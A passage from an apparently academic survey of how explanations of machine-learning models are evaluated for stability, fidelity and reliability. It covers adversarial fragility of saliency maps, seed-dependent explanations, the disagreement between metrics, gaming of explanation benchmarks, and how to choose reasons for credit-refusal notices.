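The change in the Shapley values was correct. Without the high income, the applicant with all five features would still score 0.85, but the score of the applicant without long employment would fall to 0.45 and the lender would refuse the loan. Identical explanations would not show this difference. With one-at-a-time removal, the two explanations differ even more, by a distance of 0.40, although the method is perfectly stable over repeated runs.

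A constant explanation, by contrast, gets a perfect score of 0 on maximum sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate, even if it names only city living for every applicant. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a "vacuous constant explanation" is the best possible one by their measure. Separability, one of the published criteria that Velmurugan and colleagues collected, requires different explanations for different inputs. It rules out the constant explanation, but taken literally it also rejects the Shapley values, which are rightly the same for two applicants who differ only in city living.

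Experiments also give reasons to doubt that more stable explanations are better. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough to supply reference explanations. LIME appeared to be both the least stable and the most accurate of the three. In Yeh and colleagues' tests on ImageNet photographs, the explanation with the lowest infidelity (0.04, against 0.15 or more for the others) had the highest maximum sensitivity, meaning it was the least stable. Its low infidelity is unsurprising because they had designed it to minimise infidelity, but its instability did not prevent that result.

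Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) nevertheless treated instability as a sign of a poor explanation. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, they trained a filter that withholds predictions with poor explanations, and for their benchmark tests they labelled the least stable 10% of explanations as low quality. By stability they meant agreement between explanations of the same prediction, and the rule is easier to defend in that case. If it were applied to explanations of neighbouring inputs, it could discard correct ones wherever the model's behaviour changes quickly.

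Stability and fidelity can also improve together. Yeh and colleagues found that on handwritten digits, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, reduced maximum sensitivity from 0.86 for plain gradients to 0.23, and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94, but maximum sensitivity stayed at 1.15.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that the main conflict is between describing the model at the input and describing its average behaviour over a neighbourhood. In the credit model, averaging the two applicants' Shapley values gives (0.30, 0.10, 0.25, 0.10, 0), which is smoother but describes neither applicant.

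### Tiny changes, very different explanations

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) gave early evidence that explanations are fragile in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and changed each pixel too little for a person to notice. Their attacks altered each picture in up to 300 steps, pushing the explanation further from the original, and kept the version whose explanation had changed most while the network still predicted the same class. In one example, the attack moved the heatmap for a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

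Even when each pixel became slightly lighter or darker at random, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three attribution methods tested. That figure overstates the change, because the heatmaps kept roughly the same overall shape, and counting shared pixels doesn't distinguish a shift to a neighbouring pixel from a shift across the picture. *Quantifying True Robustness* (2025) similarly argues that the usual similarity measures for text overestimate the success of attacks because they ignore synonyms.

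Explanations that consist of training examples were fragile too. Ghorbani and colleagues ranked training pictures by their influence on a network that tells roses from sunflowers. After they attacked the test picture, only two of the original top five remained in the top five on average.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found the same problem with other methods and data. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier on two-dimensional data, but their explanations for a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. In a photograph of a bull mastiff, an almost invisible alteration changed the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient heatmap looked very different. In general, methods that query the model on altered inputs were less stable than methods based on gradients.

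Agarwal and colleagues later compared six attribution methods and a random control on three data sets about credit, bail and income. They tested 100 inputs, with 50 slightly altered copies of each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best, by an average of 12.7%, when they measured change in the explanation relative to change in the network's output or internal representation.

### What comes from the model and what from the method

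Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the instability comes from the network, because the gradient correctly gives the network's slope both before and after the attack. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so no attack on the gradient can work. A deep network is more like a surface made of many nearly flat pieces, where a tiny step over an edge can change the slope completely. The problem is worse for images, because slight changes to thousands of pixels add up.

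Later theorems support part of this view. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that exact SHAP values have some stability when the model is smooth. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of straight-line distance between inputs, the explanation changes by at most 2·√d·L per unit, where d is the number of features. This limit can be loose. Across the 32 credit profiles, L is 0.46, so the limit is about 2.1, five times the largest ratio that occurs.

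Stability also depends on the explanation method. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast explanations from SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous data, can change as the input changes. The limit is the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is the width of the random noise the method adds. Doubling σ therefore halves the limit without any change to the model.

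The position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* concludes that nobody should call a model stable without naming the explanation method. Its evidence comes from three networks that classify chest X-rays, all with near-perfect scores for separating the classes. InceptionV3 scored as the most stable under one heatmap method, LayerCAM. Under another, Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 came first and InceptionV3's score was 17.3% lower.

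Instability that comes from the model matters more for some purposes than for others. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone using the model to learn about the world needs the influences that persist between neighbouring inputs, and may reasonably want explanations that are more stable than the model itself.

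### The Credibility Index

An attacker's worst case may say little about ordinary errors in business records, such as a rounded income. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, proposed the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES) for such errors. It adds random noise to each numerical feature, with a standard deviation of 3% of the feature's value, and explains 20 noisy copies of every input. The index is

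CIES(x) = max(0, 1 − average of Σ wⱼ·|φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′)| / Σ wⱼ·|φⱼ(x)|)

The average is over the noisy copies x′. The weight wⱼ is inversely proportional to the feature's rank in the original explanation, so with 20 features the top five have 63.5% of the weight. A score of 1 means the noise did not change the explanation, and 0 means the weighted change was at least as large as the explanation itself.

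If the credit applicant's only noisy copy were the applicant without long employment, the index would be 0.62. But CIES does not add noise to categorical features, so it would give every explanation in the credit model a perfect score of 1. In one of the study's own data sets, a collection of German loans, 13 of the 20 features are categorical, so the high scores there may partly reflect how little the noise could change.

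Văduva and colleagues tested four kinds of tree ensemble on data about telephone customers, loans and employee resignations, with 100 inputs for each combination. They also converted the Lipschitz ratio into a score where 1 is perfect, and calculated the correlation between CIES and the stability of the model's predictions.

| Model | CIES with SHAP | Lipschitz score | Correlation of CIES with prediction stability |
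|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.927 | 0.839 | 0.72 |
| CatBoost | 0.924 | 0.307 | 0.38 |
| LightGBM | 0.863 | 0.144 | 0.33 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.159 | 0.44 |

CatBoost scores almost as well as the random forest on CIES but much worse on the Lipschitz score. Văduva and colleagues explain that boosted models give volatile attributions to a few unimportant features, which CIES discounts. Scale may also contribute, because standard software often expresses the attributions of boosted models in log-odds and those of random forests in probabilities. A larger scale inflates the Lipschitz ratio, while CIES divides the scale out.

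The last column shows how much the index reflects the model's smoothness. For random forests, about half of the variation in CIES between inputs is shared with the stability of the predictions. For the other models, the share is between 11% and 20%.

Averages also hide low scores for individual explanations. On the employee data, where only 16% of people resigned, the researchers retrained each model after adding artificial examples of people who resigned. This raised the random forest's F1 from 0.172 to 0.333 but lowered its CIES from 0.936 to 0.772. LightGBM's CIES fell from 0.936 to 0.700, and some of its individual explanations scored 0.

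Văduva and colleagues give weak evidence for their claim that CIES discriminates better than a version with equal weights. They base it on the two versions giving significantly different scores in all 24 comparisons, which shows only that the scores differ. The equal-weight version separated the four models more widely, with a gap of 0.133 between best and worst, compared with 0.079 for CIES.

Their claim that the comparison between models stays much the same with LIME does not fit the results on the original employee data. There, XGBoost was last of the four with SHAP but second with LIME, while LightGBM went from joint second to last. LIME also draws a new random sample for each noisy copy, so its CIES includes variation that would appear even without noise in the input.

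### Retraining on the same data

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so different random seeds can produce different models from the same data. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, studied how this affects explanations of CamemBERT, a French language model. They trained 200 copies to separate news reports from opinion pieces, changing only the seed, and kept 100 whose accuracies did not differ significantly. They explained classifications only for texts that all 100 models put in the same class. Their explanation method, layer-wise relevance propagation, traces the output back through the network to give each word a relevance score. It has no random step, so any variation had to come from the models.

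Bogaert and colleagues compared two scores for the stability of explanations across models. The signal-to-noise ratio divides the variance between words in the average explanation by the average variance of each word's relevance across models. It can stay the same when words swap relevance between models, even though the explanations then differ much more in which words matter. They therefore prefer to correlate each model's explanation with the average of explanations from other models and take the mean of those correlations. This score ignores a constant added to every word's relevance, so they also recommend plotting the spread for each word.

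Explanations were much more stable when the researchers trained only CamemBERT's final classifying layer. For one 51-word text, only ten different words appeared among the seven most relevant across all 100 models trained this way. When the researchers trained the whole network, most of the words in the text appeared in at least one model's top seven.

Such disagreement can reflect a real difference between the models. Suppose again that income and employment always go together in the lender's records, and that the retrained model sometimes gives the 0.40 for income alone and sometimes for employment alone. The two models agree on every recorded applicant. For the applicant with all five features, their Shapley values are (0.40, 0, 0.25, 0.10, 0) and (0, 0.40, 0.25, 0.10, 0), which correlate at −0.33. Both explanations are correct, and they show a difference that accuracy on the records cannot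 reveal. A new applicant with everything except long employment would score 0.85 with the income model and 0.45 with the employment model.

Averaging the explanations would lose this information. If half of a large collection of retrained models used income and half used employment, the average explanation would be (0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.10, 0), which describes none of the models. Bogaert and colleagues note that their 100 explanations might also fall into clusters, but leave the question for later work.

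Implementation invariance, one of the criteria collected by Velmurugan and colleagues, requires identical explanations for two models that are trained on the same data and make the same predictions. This is reasonable if the predictions agree on every possible input. If they agree only on the recorded inputs, the correct explanations of the income and employment models would fail the criterion.

The amount of variation also depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained models on ten-word sentences that contained either "John" or "James". All the models they kept were 100% accurate and produced almost identical explanations, which placed nearly all the relevance on the name. When the researchers replaced "James" with a random word, the models were still 100% accurate, but the correlation between explanations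 fell to about 0.7 for sentences without "John".

This drop could occur even if all the models relied on the same evidence, the absence of "John". An attribution can give relevance only to words that are present, so it would have to spread the relevance over words that did not matter. A deterministic method can thus turn small differences between models into disagreement about irrelevant words.

On real texts, explanations were more stable for models that separated astrophysics from mathematics abstracts than for models that separated news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabularies, though the two sets of texts also differed in length and language.

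A tester can check whether a disagreement between explanations reflects a real difference between the models by removing the disputed words from the text and querying each model again. If each model's output changes mainly when the words its own explanation ranks highly are removed, the models do differ.

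## Whether the measures agree and can be trusted

The scores in the preceding sections also need testing, but nobody has a list of correct explanations for an opaque model to test them against. Psychologists have the same problem with personality tests. They distinguish validity, which means that a test measures what it is meant to measure, from reliability, which means that it gives consistent results. A test can be reliable without being valid, like a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high, but an unreliable test cannot be valid. Most studies of explanation scores start with reliability because it can be measured without knowing the right answers.

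### Consistency from picture to picture

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) scored the same set of explanation methods separately on each picture, so that the scores could be compared across pictures. They trained one network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions for all 10,000 test pictures with four attribution methods and an edge filter that does not use the network. They scored the heatmaps by AOPC, once removing the most important pixels first and once the least important. They also used a simpler score, the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the fall in output when that pixel alone is replaced.

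If the scores are consistent, they should rank the methods similarly on every picture. Krippendorff's α measures this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 when all the pictures produce the same ranking and about 0 when the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

| Score | α, pixels replaced by the mean colour | α, pixels replaced by random colours |
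|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| AOPC, 100 most important pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| AOPC, 100 least important pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The highest agreement in the study, 0.48, dropped to 0.37 without the edge filter, because the filter's consistently low rank had made the agreement look better. The method with the best average score is therefore not a safe choice for a new picture.

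A low α does not prove that a score is faulty, because if the methods vary in quality from picture to picture, a perfect score's rankings would vary too. The low correlations between scores are more damaging, because all of these scores are supposed to measure fidelity. Across pictures, the correlation between the single-pixel score and AOPC with the most important pixels first ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for plain gradients.

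The two versions of AOPC were positively correlated for every method, most strongly for SHAP (0.77). They should be negatively correlated, because a good explanation should have a high AOPC when the most important pixels are removed first and a low one when the least important are removed first. Some pictures are probably easier to disrupt than others, so the network's confidence falls whichever pixels the tester removes. The AOPC scores of different methods also tended to rise and fall together across pictures when the most important pixels were removed first, which fits this interpretation.

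The edge filter even got the best score when the least important pixels were removed first. Tomsett and colleagues explain that it gives low importance to large areas of plain colour, which can be replaced by the mean colour with little loss. They also found a problem with methods such as SHAP that give negative values to pixels counting against the predicted class. Removing those pixels should raise the network's confidence, but on 59% of the pictures it was already above 99% and had little room to rise. These methods did beat random removal on the 1,600 pictures where confidence was 80% or less. The study used one network and one data set, so it shows only that fidelity scores can be unreliable.

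### Slight noise and severe disruption

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a software framework that tests scores by disturbing the picture or the network. It adds either slight noise, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, or severe noise, which changes it. For example, to disturb the network, it multiplies the weights by random numbers that average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for slight noise and 2 for severe noise. It then explains the prediction again and recalculates the score.

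The overall result, from 0 to 1, is the average of four numbers. Two come from a statistical test of whether the scores have shifted, which should happen only after severe noise. The third is how often the explanation methods keep their ranks after slight noise, and the fourth is how often a score gets worse after severe noise. The table gives results for ImageNet, averaged over disturbances to the picture and to the network.

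| Score | Overall | Ranks kept after slight noise | Score worse after severe noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Parameter-randomisation test | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Gini index | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Entropy | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

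The 0.34 for faithfulness correlation is about what chance would give, because the ImageNet test compared three explanation methods and a random reshuffling of three methods leaves each one in its old place a third of the time. The noise was too slight to change any prediction, and it may not have caused the changes in ranking. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels, so its ranking could vary about as much between two runs on the same picture.

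The overall figures are harder to interpret. MetaQuantus treats a high p-value from the statistical test after slight noise as good. But if slight noise has no systematic effect, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, so even an excellent measure would typically score about 0.5 here instead of 1. Fifteen of the 20 values that Hedström and colleagues report for ImageNet are between 0.45 and 0.6.

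It is also doubtful that a good score should get worse after severe noise, because the software generates new explanations for the scrambled network, and an accurate method could explain that network accurately. Entropy does badly on this criterion, but a scrambled network's explanations need not be more complex. Hedström's team tested only image classifiers and warns that a reliable score may still not be valid.

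### Seventeen methods ranked by twenty metrics

In the largest comparison, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues applied 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics to photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (objects recorded as sets of points in space), 7,560 combinations in all. Eleven of the metrics measure fidelity, six stability and three complexity. For each method, they tested whether the metrics in a group gave it significantly more similar ranks than random ranking would. On images, the fidelity metrics passed this test in 44% of cases on average, the stability metrics in 40% and the complexity metrics in all of them.

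The individual fidelity ranks for images, where 1 is best and 17 worst, show how large the disagreements can be.

| Explanation method | Pixel flipping | Region perturbation | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 17 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 10 | 9 |
| Occlusion | 16 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| LRP Attention | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 17 |

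LRP Attention, which combines a network's attention weights with relevance scores traced back from the output, ranks first on three metrics and last on sufficiency. Occlusion ranks 16th on pixel flipping and 3rd on region perturbation, although both tests remove the most important parts of the picture first and differ mainly in the size of the pieces they remove. Region perturbation may favour Occlusion because Occlusion also works by covering patches, so the test repeats much of its calculation.

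Klein and colleagues propose ranking each method on every metric by its typical score across data sets and models, then reporting the average and spread of its ranks. The spread is useful because it shows how much the metrics disagree. The average depends on which metrics are included. At least six of the eleven fidelity metrics remove or restore pixels in order of importance, while only one is sufficiency. LRP Attention would have a much worse average rank if those proportions were reversed.

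They recommend Expected Gradients, which averages gradients over many baseline pictures, because it was consistently among the best for fidelity and stability. Their tables support this for images and scans. But on point clouds, its average fidelity rank was 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the 7.5 expected from a random ranking.

On the medical scans, three correlation-based fidelity metrics ranked all 17 methods in exactly the same order. This agreement is also suspicious, because most of the ranks follow the order in which the benchmark lists the methods. Real agreement probably would not produce this pattern, but tied or missing scores could.

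### Tests on models with known workings

Researchers can work around the lack of correct answers by testing explanations on a model whose workings they can read. A 2021 study of LIME and SHAP did this with logistic regression and naive Bayes, and Guidotti's tests of surrogates also used models with known workings. The same approach can test a score, because a good score should be higher for the correct explanation than for a wrong one.

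However, readable models are often too easy a test for these scores. If the credit model added 0.20 for high income and 0.20 for long employment, instead of 0.40 for either or both, an applicant with all five features would still score 0.85. But Shapley values and one-at-a-time removal would both give (0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.10, 0). When removal means setting a feature to 0, this attribution has an infidelity of 0 and a faithfulness correlation of 1 for sets of one to four features, and its top-ranked features are always the best ones to remove. All the scores would pass the test and agree with one another. They disagree on the original model because income and employment interact in it, which they don't do in an additive model.

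In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues generated pictures by fixed rules so that they could derive the correct heatmaps, but this restricted them to very simple models. The results did not show how the scores behaved on more complex models and data, so the researchers reported the experiments only in a footnote.

A model can also be readable without having a single correct attribution. We know everything about the original credit model, yet there are good arguments for giving income an attribution of 0.20 and for giving it 0. Human labels don't settle such questions either, because, as Hedström and colleagues point out, a model may not be using the part of a picture that an expert marked as relevant.

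Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, compared explanations with a partly known correct answer. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from a target class and two from other classes, and assumed that the evidence for the target class lay in its own two photographs. Precision is then the share of positive attribution that falls on those two. Counting negative attribution as well gives equivalents of other classifier measures, such as accuracy and F1.

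These scores were more consistent than the removal scores in Tomsett's study. With ResNet-50, Krippendorff's α for precision was 0.88 on squares of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on squares from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Precision's α was below 0.6 for VGG11, an older network. For the methods that also give negative attributions, α on ImageNet ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the score.

But precision is a much easier test for an explanation to pass than a removal test. Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that a method that put all its importance on one pixel of the correct photograph would get a perfect score and help nobody. A low score is also ambiguous, because either the explanation or the classifier could be at fault. Precision was much lower on squares that mixed two similar breeds of mountain dog, as the researchers had expected, because the classifiers struggle to tell the breeds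 apart.

### Raising a score without improving the explanation

A removal test queries the model on inputs that would never occur in normal use, so a developer can decide how the model behaves on those inputs. Suppose high income and long employment always occur together in the lender's records, and the lender adds a rule that anyone with only one of them scores 0. No recorded applicant's score changes. Before the rule, an explanation that names only high income had a comprehensiveness of 0, because employment kept the score at 0.85 when income was removed. Now removing income lowers the score to 0, so the same explanation has a comprehensiveness of 0.85, the highest possible value for this applicant.

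Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this with language models in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.) The researchers trained a second network to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the words an explanation had named, or contained only the remaining words. The combined system passed complete texts to the original model. It assigned full confidence to the original prediction when given only the named words, and no confidence when given only the remaining words. The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews, with the top 10% of words as the explanation.

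| Explanation | Original model | With the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The predictions on complete reviews did not change, and the F1 score stayed at 92.4, but random words now scored higher than any genuine explanation of the original model. Sufficiency hardly moved on these reviews, because the model was already 86% confident on average when it saw only the named words. Both scores also have limits. If the model's confidence on the full text is c, comprehensiveness can't exceed c, and the gain in confidence from seeing only the named words can't exceed 1 − c, so the two add up to 1 at most. On a set of yes/no questions, LIME with the second network reached that maximum.

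Hsia and colleagues say that the explanations of complete texts typically stay the same too. This is plausible for attention and gradients, which need only the complete text. It is less clear for LIME, which queries the model on texts with missing words and so could trigger the second network.

In EVAL-X, one proposed defence, the tester rather than the developer trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts, then checks whether it can predict the right answer from only the words the explanation names. This is meant to catch explanations that encode the answer, for example by naming a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

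Hsia's team got high EVAL-X scores by selecting the words in each review that were most typical of the predicted class in the training data. With ten words per review, the evaluator was 83.7% accurate, close enough to the original model's 92.5% to escape detection by their criterion. With 100 words, it reached 92.4%. These explanations used nothing from the model except its prediction. Unlike punctuation marks, words typical of positive reviews are some evidence that a review is positive. But they describe the text, so a high EVAL-X score is no evidence that the model used those words.

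A tester can also change which method scores best without changing the model or the explanations. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three methods on handwritten digits using a fidelity score where lower is better. When they replaced pixels with random noise, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored worst at 25.19, behind Kernel SHAP at 23.94 and plain gradients at 20.23. When they blurred the pixels instead, LRP scored best at 19.31, ahead of plain gradients at 22.96 and Kernel SHAP at 24.87. Both replacements are common in published work, so a reader would have no reason to object to either.

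Wickstrøm's team treat the manipulation of test settings as an optimisation problem. A dishonest tester searches the settings that other researchers would accept for the one that gives a favoured method the best score or the largest lead over its rivals. Even three patch sizes, four replacement values, two ways of summarising the curve and two ways of scaling the attributions give 48 versions of the same test. An honest tester who tries several versions and reports the clearest result can end up choosing the same version as a dishonest one.

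To reduce the influence of any single setting, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which compares explanation methods by their ranks across many settings. Someone still has to choose the range of settings. Fixing the settings before seeing any results would prevent researchers from choosing ones that favour a particular method, but the results would still depend on the settings.

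### Different scores can answer different questions

Fidelity scores may disagree because they are poor measures. In 2025, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues, who quote this conclusion, argue that much of the disagreement has a different cause. Their evidence includes an invented model with four yes/no features, whose score is 20 when all four are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, calculating sufficiency and comprehensiveness from the top two features of each.

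| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | first and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution does best on each score. Infidelity here removes one feature at a time, so the attribution that lists the four individual losses does best. That attribution ranks the first two features highest, but they score only 1 on their own, so it has the worst sufficiency. Removing the third and fourth features leaves only those two and lowers the score by 19 points, so the attribution that ranks the third and fourth highest has the best comprehensiveness. All the scores use the same model and baseline, and none involves sampling, so measurement error cannot explain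 the reversals.

Shanklin's team describe every such score by three components: which altered inputs the tester compares with the original, how the tester assesses the model's response to each, and how they combine the assessments into a single number.

| Score | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the change the attribution predicts | Average |
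| Faithfulness correlation | Random feature sets of one size removed | Fall in output, paired with the set's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | All named features removed | Fall in output | None needed, as there is one comparison |
| AOPC | Top features removed in growing sets | Fall in output | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the named features kept | How much of the output remains | None needed, as there is one comparison |

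On one view, "faithfulness" is an incomplete requirement, because an explanation must be accurate about the model but a list of features can be read as more than one claim. "High income and no arrears" could mean that the approval depended on those two facts, or that they would have been enough for approval. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. On this view, a tester should first decide which claim the explanation's users need, and then choose the matching test.

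This is persuasive for the scores in the table, but the framework covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on original and altered inputs. It excludes tests that trace a network's internal computation. A researcher who thinks an explanation must follow that computation has a different idea of accuracy. The finding that all these scores share one idea of accuracy therefore depends partly on which scores the framework includes.

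A difference in purpose does not justify every disagreement. When faithfulness correlation ranks three methods differently after imperceptible noise is added, no purpose could justify the change, and Miró-Nicolau's complaint applies. When comprehensiveness and sufficiency are calculated exactly and rank different explanations highest, both results are correct, and the disagreement is no reason to discard either measure as unreliable. The choice of replacement value for removed pixels is harder to classify. A loan applicant may have good reason to want a comparison with an approved applicant, but it is difficult to think of a use that requires noise instead of blur.

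### Choosing a test for credit-refusal notices

Shanklin's team try out their approach on American credit-refusal notices. The regulations forbid leaving out a principal reason, but they do not require the creditor to describe how a factor counted against the applicant or to use a particular method for choosing the reasons. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making creditors account for their decisions, and to help applicants improve their position or correct mistakes.

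Shanklin and colleagues show that the Wells Fargo procedure, which ranks factors by their Shapley values against an approved reference profile, is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation. They also ask whether the law and the purpose of the notice justify two of the procedure's choices.

They find good grounds for using someone close to the passing score as the reference profile. The notice has to explain why the applicant was refused instead of approved, and the applicant needs to know where the application fell short. One of the regulator's examples compares applicants with the average for people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

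In the credit model, for example, an applicant who has no arrears but lacks high income, long employment and a home scores 0.35, below the cut-off of 0.48. This is 0.50 less than the score of an applicant with all five features, with 0.20 of the difference due to income, 0.20 to employment and 0.10 to the home. A notice with three reasons would list the lack of a home, although owning one would have raised the score only to 0.45 and the lender would still have refused.

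The lowest approved score is 0.50. One applicant reaches it through long employment alone. Compared with that applicant, the refused applicant falls short only on employment, and home ownership correctly drops out of the reasons. But another applicant reaches 0.50 through high income alone, and that comparison would make income the only reason. Several applicants can therefore be equally close to the passing score and give different reasons for the refusal. Averaging over them, as in the regulator's example, would avoid an arbitrary choice.

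The other choice, how to treat factors that act together, is unsettled. Shapley values divide a joint effect among the factors so that it isn't counted in full more than once. That would justify the bank's ranking if "principal reasons" meant the largest shares of the shortfall, but the law does not say so, and a notice doesn't report shares. The purpose of helping applicants is a reason against the ranking in cases like the invented file with a short credit history and high credit use, where the notice leaves out the most useful corrections.

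Ranking factors by their individual effects does not work in every case. When either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, this method gives both a score of zero. Shanklin's team leave this question unresolved, along with the assessment and aggregation components. Creditors therefore keep some freedom to choose the method that produces the most convenient reasons, the same freedom Wickstrøm's team exploited in the laboratory. Requiring creditors to publish and justify their choices would at least let others challenge them.

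### Agreement with human judgement

Complexity metrics are meant to predict how hard people will find an explanation, so human judgement is the natural standard for them. On images, the three in Klein and colleagues' benchmark (the Gini index, entropy and effective complexity) agreed closely with each other but not with the researchers' own judgement. Klein's team considered GradCAM's heatmaps, which typically mark one compact region, less noisy than most, but the metrics ranked GradCAM between 11th and 13th of 17 for simplicity. All three ranked LRP first because it concentrates importance on very few pixels.

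This happens because these metrics treat every pixel separately, so a compact patch of a thousand equally important pixels gets the same complexity score as a thousand scattered over the picture. Klein's team relied on their own impressions rather than a user study. They recommend either new metrics or a return to testing with people.

Agreement with people's ratings would be weak evidence that a fidelity measure works, because people may give a low rating to an accurate explanation of a bad model, such as LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier. Fresz and colleagues add that people in user studies tend to overestimate how well they understand a model, so their approval can mislead even when they are judging their own understanding.

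In benchmark tests of their 2025 filter, Stradiotti and colleagues used low stability as the sign of a poor explanation. Success on those tests shows that the filter can predict a stability score, but not that people would reject the explanations it rejects. To test whether they would, researchers have to compare the filter's choices with people's ratings.
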